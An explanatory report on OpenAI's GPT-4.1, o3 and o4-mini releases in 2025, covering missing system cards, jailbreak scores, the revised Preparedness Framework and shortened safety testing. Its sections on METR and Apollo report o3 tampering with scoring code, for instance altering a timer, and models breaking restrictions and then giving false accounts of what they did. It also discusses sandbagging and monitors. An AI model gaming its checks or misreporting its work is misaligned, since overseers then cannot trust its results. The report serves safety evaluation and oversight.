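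OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, telling TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, replied that system cards are the industry's main tool for being open about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that gains in efficiency also matter for safety. A faster, cheaper model may be no better at any single harmful task, but it lets someone make many more attempts for the same money.

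OpenAI's pledges, as worded, cover only frontier models, so it had a good case that GPT-4.1 did not require a safety report. GPT-4.1 beat o1 and o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's own table, but it scored 66.3% on GPQA, where both exceeded 75%. It did not lead in coding either, since deep research had scored higher on SWE-bench Verified and, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 70%.

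However, OpenAI had previously published more than it had pledged to. Less than seven weeks earlier, in February, it had described GPT-4.5 in the same words but still published a full system card, with the test results that the description summarised. In April, it gave that description as its reason for publishing no test results for GPT-4.1.

The missing results would have been most useful on autonomy. GPT-4.1 scored between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 Low on autonomy and o3-mini Medium, though it had tested o3-mini in a more favourable setup. It was also advertising GPT-4.1 as considerably better at powering agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Either rating would have permitted the release, but outsiders could not tell which applied, or whether OpenAI had rated the model at all.

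SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, found in its own tests that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported later in April. SplxAI has a commercial interest in alarming results, and such a ratio depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Early testers had also told OpenAI that GPT-4.1 could take instructions more literally, so safety instructions that worked for GPT-4o may have needed rewriting. The finding was a good reason to ask for OpenAI's own results, but it is weak evidence of how much riskier GPT-4.1 was in practice.

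OpenAI published some of those results on 14 May, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT's paying subscribers. It also launched the Safety Evaluations Hub that day, a website with its models' scores on refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicting instructions. OpenAI described the contents as a "subset" of its safety results and said it would update them periodically, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. The hub did not include Preparedness ratings.

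Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision not to publish a card. He argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new kinds of input or output and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so it raised different safety questions from a frontier model.

The hub's scores show why that defence is incomplete. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers to standard harmful requests and 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test that uses jailbreak techniques from the research literature. OpenAI's StrongReject score measures how safely a model responds to the 10% of techniques that work best against it for each harmful request. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI had reported 0.34 for GPT-4.5, 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for o1. If it ran the test the same way for the hub, GPT-4.1 was somewhat easier to jailbreak than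 GPT-4o and much easier than o1.

VentureBeat took the 0.96 as a sign of robust safety under typical use, which is fair for typical users. The 0.23 is more relevant to someone determined to misuse the model, who would look for the technique that works. A model can be less capable than o3 and still be easier to misuse. Developers had been building products on GPT-4.1 for a month when OpenAI released the figure.

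OpenAI has since documented its releases more thoroughly, though unevenly. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 includes an appendix with evaluations of the family's other models. In April 2026, OpenAI published a card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a successor to GPT-4o's image generator. But its card for GPT-5.4, also from 2026, covers the Thinking version and leaves out Pro.

### Whether the law now requires a report

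No law required OpenAI to publish a safety report in April 2025. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including OpenAI, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

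SB 53 defines a frontier model by training compute. GPT-4.5 might meet that definition, even though OpenAI called it "not a frontier model" in early 2025. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and GPT-4.5 would be over the law's threshold if it used ten times as much. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute for GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law would have required a report on it. Such a report might not have included the StrongReject score, because the required assessments concern catastrophic risks.

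The European Union's threshold is lower. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, which sets out how developers of these models can comply with the act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on each such model. They must publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code is voluntary, but the act is binding, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce the act's rules on these models since August 2026. A new model of GPT-4.1's size may well fall under these rules, but its developer could give the safety report to the regulator without publishing it.

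## April 2025: o3, o4-mini and the shortened safety tests

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, two days after GPT-4.1. It had planned to build o3 into GPT-5 rather than offer it separately. Altman reversed that plan on 4 April, saying o3 and o4-mini would come out in "probably" a couple of weeks and GPT-5 a few months after that. He wrote that combining everything in one system had turned out harder than OpenAI expected, and that the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'*.

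The main novelty of o3 and o4-mini was tool use. In its launch post, OpenAI (2025) described them as its first reasoning models that could use every tool in ChatGPT, and they could do so while reasoning. o3 could search the web, write Python code to analyse what it found, and continue reasoning from the result. It could also enlarge or rotate a blurry or upside-down photograph as one of its reasoning steps. Deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, already searched and ran code in this way, but it took many minutes, while o3 usually answered in under a minute. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the models when and how to use tools.

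o3 cost developers $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a third less than o1. o4-mini cost the same as o3-mini, as Willison (2025), in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, noted.

### The preview and the released model

The o3 that OpenAI released scored well below the version it had previewed in December. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the December preview had scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with the limits lifted. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize excluded the result because o3 tended to return answers to the easier puzzles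 first.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the preview and released versions of o3 were different models. The preview handled only text and used more compute per question than OpenAI made available in the product. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. It did not train the released model directly on the puzzles, and it tuned that model for chat.

The gap was similar on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI had reported 25.2% in December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had seen many of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. That access made people suspicious of the December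 score, but extra compute is a simpler explanation for the gap, since OpenAI acknowledged using it on ARC-AGI. Neither score is very precise, because 42% of the problems had errors, which Epoch AI addressed in an update in June 2026.

The o3 that OpenAI sold was a different and weaker model than the one it had first announced under that name. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, wrote less accurately that the model had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated. The difference between versions also affects safety tests, because a result from one checkpoint may not hold for the version people use.

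### The revised Preparedness Framework

On 15 April, the day before the release, OpenAI replaced the Preparedness Framework it had published in 2023. The new version tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irremediable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Three categories qualified: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research.

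OpenAI moved some other dangers to a list of "research categories". It studies these threats and develops tests for them but has not set High and Critical thresholds. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that autonomy was advancing too quickly to be left out of the tracked categories.

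OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. It argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion.

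Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called dropping the persuasion category a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An outside safety researcher who asked not to be named found it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to measure before release. The tests in the GPT-4.5 card partly support the researcher's view, since the model being persuaded in them was standing in for a human victim. But investigations of misuse begin only once a model is in use, and OpenAI dropped the category while its models' persuasion scores were rising.

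The revision also changed the rule for releasing dangerous models. The 2023 version allowed a release only if the model was rated Medium or lower after safeguards. The new version rates ability alone, and OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The old rating already took safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than Goldman and Kahn suggested when they presented it as a retreat from a promise never to release anything above medium risk. But the new rule leaves more to the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership.

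OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. They had been useful to outsiders because they showed that o3-mini had moved up a level on autonomy and that deep research had done so on cybersecurity. The o3 card states only that o3 and o4-mini are below High.

### The clause on rivals, and Adler's objection

Another new clause allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company first to confirm that the situation has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

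The reasoning behind this is sensible, since strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model. Goldman and Kahn reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus nevertheless saw a race to the bottom. The conditions address part of that worry, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could also lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, which would then set the standard for all of them.

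Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised the missing GPT-4.1 card, was "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated the framework, but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In the 2023 version, OpenAI had promised to test models that it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question, for example by training them further in biology. The new version ties testing to the access users are expected to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test a model if OpenAI releases its weights, the files needed to run and modify it.

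OpenAI reasons that someone who can only send questions to a model cannot retrain it. That is fair as an estimate of present danger, but tests of fine-tuned models also show what a thief could do with a stolen copy and give early warning of what the next model may be able to do without special training. OpenAI did test a helpful-only version of o3, which it had trained not to refuse requests. That version reveals what the model already knows, but it has not had extra training in a dangerous subject.

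### Days instead of months

On 11 April, four days before the new framework, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's retelling, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, says some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who was testing a model at the time called this "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3. METR also complained that it had had little time with o3, according to press coverage of the release.

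OpenAI pointed to its automated tests and said testers worked on nearly final models. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that talk of reduced testing was not very fair. In the launch post for o3, OpenAI referred to its "most rigorous safety program to date".

Automation explains some of the fall in testing time. By 2025 OpenAI could rerun a collection of tests on each new model, and the new framework calls for such "scalable" evaluations because releases were coming more often. But these tests save little time for a person looking into something unexpected. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that GPT-4's testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing.

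The o3 system card gives the length of only one set of tests, METR's, which took 15 days. That was longer than the "less than a week" in press accounts and about twice as long as METR had for GPT-4.5. OpenAI published no figure for its own tests, so outsiders could not check whether its testing programme was its most rigorous.

OpenAI was also reorganising the work behind those tests. Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness some weeks earlier and that OpenAI had not announced it publicly. OpenAI said it had spread Preparedness work across several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance.

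### What the card reported

OpenAI published the o3 and o4-mini system card on the day of the release, the first under the new framework. In it, OpenAI (2025) concluded that neither model reached High in any tracked category, but repeated February's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

OpenAI had added a monitor to guard against such help. The monitor is a reasoning model that reads conversations and can block answers. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to obtain dangerous biological information and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor blocked 305 of them (98.7%). The simulation did not include attackers who change their approach after being blocked, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring for those cases.

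The most striking self-improvement result came from a test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own engineers, on which o3 scored 44% and o4-mini 39%. o3-mini had scored 0% in January, probably because of confusion over its tools. The threshold for High is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI judged that o3 fell short of this because it did poorly on open-ended work. On PaperBench, which tests whether a model can replicate recent AI research papers from scratch, o3 scored 18%, below o1's 23%.

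Even the 44% may overstate how useful the code was, because the test counts any change that passes hidden automated checks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a small trial on real software tasks in which an AI agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed human review.

The card also reported that o3 gave false answers twice as often as o1 on PersonQA, a test of factual questions about people. It describes the scores as accuracy on attempted answers, but each model's right and wrong shares would then add up to 100%, and they do not. If the scores are shares of all questions, the remainder are questions the model declined, and the figures are as follows.

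| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

On this reading, o3 answered 29 more questions in every hundred than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI said this was because o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which fits the figures. o3 may have stored every fact that o1 did and guessed more often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, o1 scores higher, by 31 points to 26. OpenAI released o3 while stating that it needed more research to understand the cause.

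### METR and Apollo

METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models. It estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, longer than for any other public model and above the trend METR had projected. (METR had updated its tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 30 minutes it found for GPT-4.5.)

METR also caught o3 reward hacking, or exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, in roughly 1% of all attempts. The rate varied widely between tasks. In one task, where the model had to make code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR counted successful hacks as failures when calculating the time horizon.

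METR's later post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that such cheating was far more common where the model could see the scoring code, and that METR had seen similar behaviour in the released o3. When asked afterwards, o3 often answered that its approach was not what the user wanted, so many of the cases were probably not simple misunderstandings. METR considered the cheating fairly harmless because it was easy to spot, and was more worried that training might teach later models to hide it.

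Apollo Research tested o3 and o4-mini for deception and found that they schemed less than o1. Both still sometimes broke a restriction or a promise in pursuit of a goal and then gave a false account of what they had done. Apollo had strongly encouraged the models to pursue those goals, so the results are better evidence of what the models can do than of how often they do it in ordinary use. Apollo thought that catastrophic harm from scheming was unlikely but that smaller harms were possible, such as a model misleading a user about a mistake in its code.

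Apollo also measured how well the models could sabotage other AI systems when told to. It planned to run each test up to five times, but "operational constraints" limited some tests to a single run, and it got no results for certain o3 tests. The card does not specify the constraints, so time may or may not have been one of them. OpenAI released o3 with part of this testing incomplete.

### What a short test can establish

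A short test can show that a behaviour exists. Five clear cases of tampering are enough to show that o3 will tamper with a scoring program, and more time would not have changed that. How often it does so is much less certain, because with only 24 runs, the 95% confidence interval for this task extends from about 9% to 40%.

Showing that a behaviour is absent is harder. If a model misbehaves in a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing no example in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 98% chance of not appearing in 24 runs, and a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000. A widely used product may receive millions of requests a day, so behaviour that rare would still occur often.

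Computers can do many runs at once, so more runs do not always take more days. The slow part is the human work of reading what the model did, fixing a setup that holds it back, and designing a new test when something surprising happens.

Longer tests would still leave some questions open. METR saw no sign that o3 was sandbagging, but warned that it might not be able to detect sandbagging from the model's outputs and would probably need to see its internal reasoning. It also repeated its view that testing a finished model supports only limited assurances, and suggested testing during development. Outsiders knew little about how o3 was developed. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre that scores AI developers on openness, gave OpenAI no credit in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* for disclosing how much data or compute it had used for o3.

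METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. That judgement is plausible for a model that failed half the tasks that take people an hour and a half. But it depends on o3's limited abilities, and the same evidence would support it less well for a more capable model.

### Outside testing since o3

METR's access improved within months. In a pilot, OpenAI ran a METR classifier over o3's hidden reasoning from some of METR's past tests and shared a sample of the results. METR could then confirm that the cheating also showed up in the reasoning.

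For GPT-5, released in August 2025, AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the test results misleading. METR called the evaluation a big step forward. The reasoning review and checklist addressed METR's main complaint about o3 better than a longer test of outputs alone would have, although METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers.

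Models have since become much harder to test. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Tasks that take a skilled person several working days are expensive to write and time, and fewer of them fit into two weeks of testing.

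In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. The three dispute OpenAI's account and said they feared that what it said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

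The public accounts do not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share with outsiders, even an approved tester. But the access METR gained after o3 depends on employees answering its questions frankly, and they may now be more guarded.
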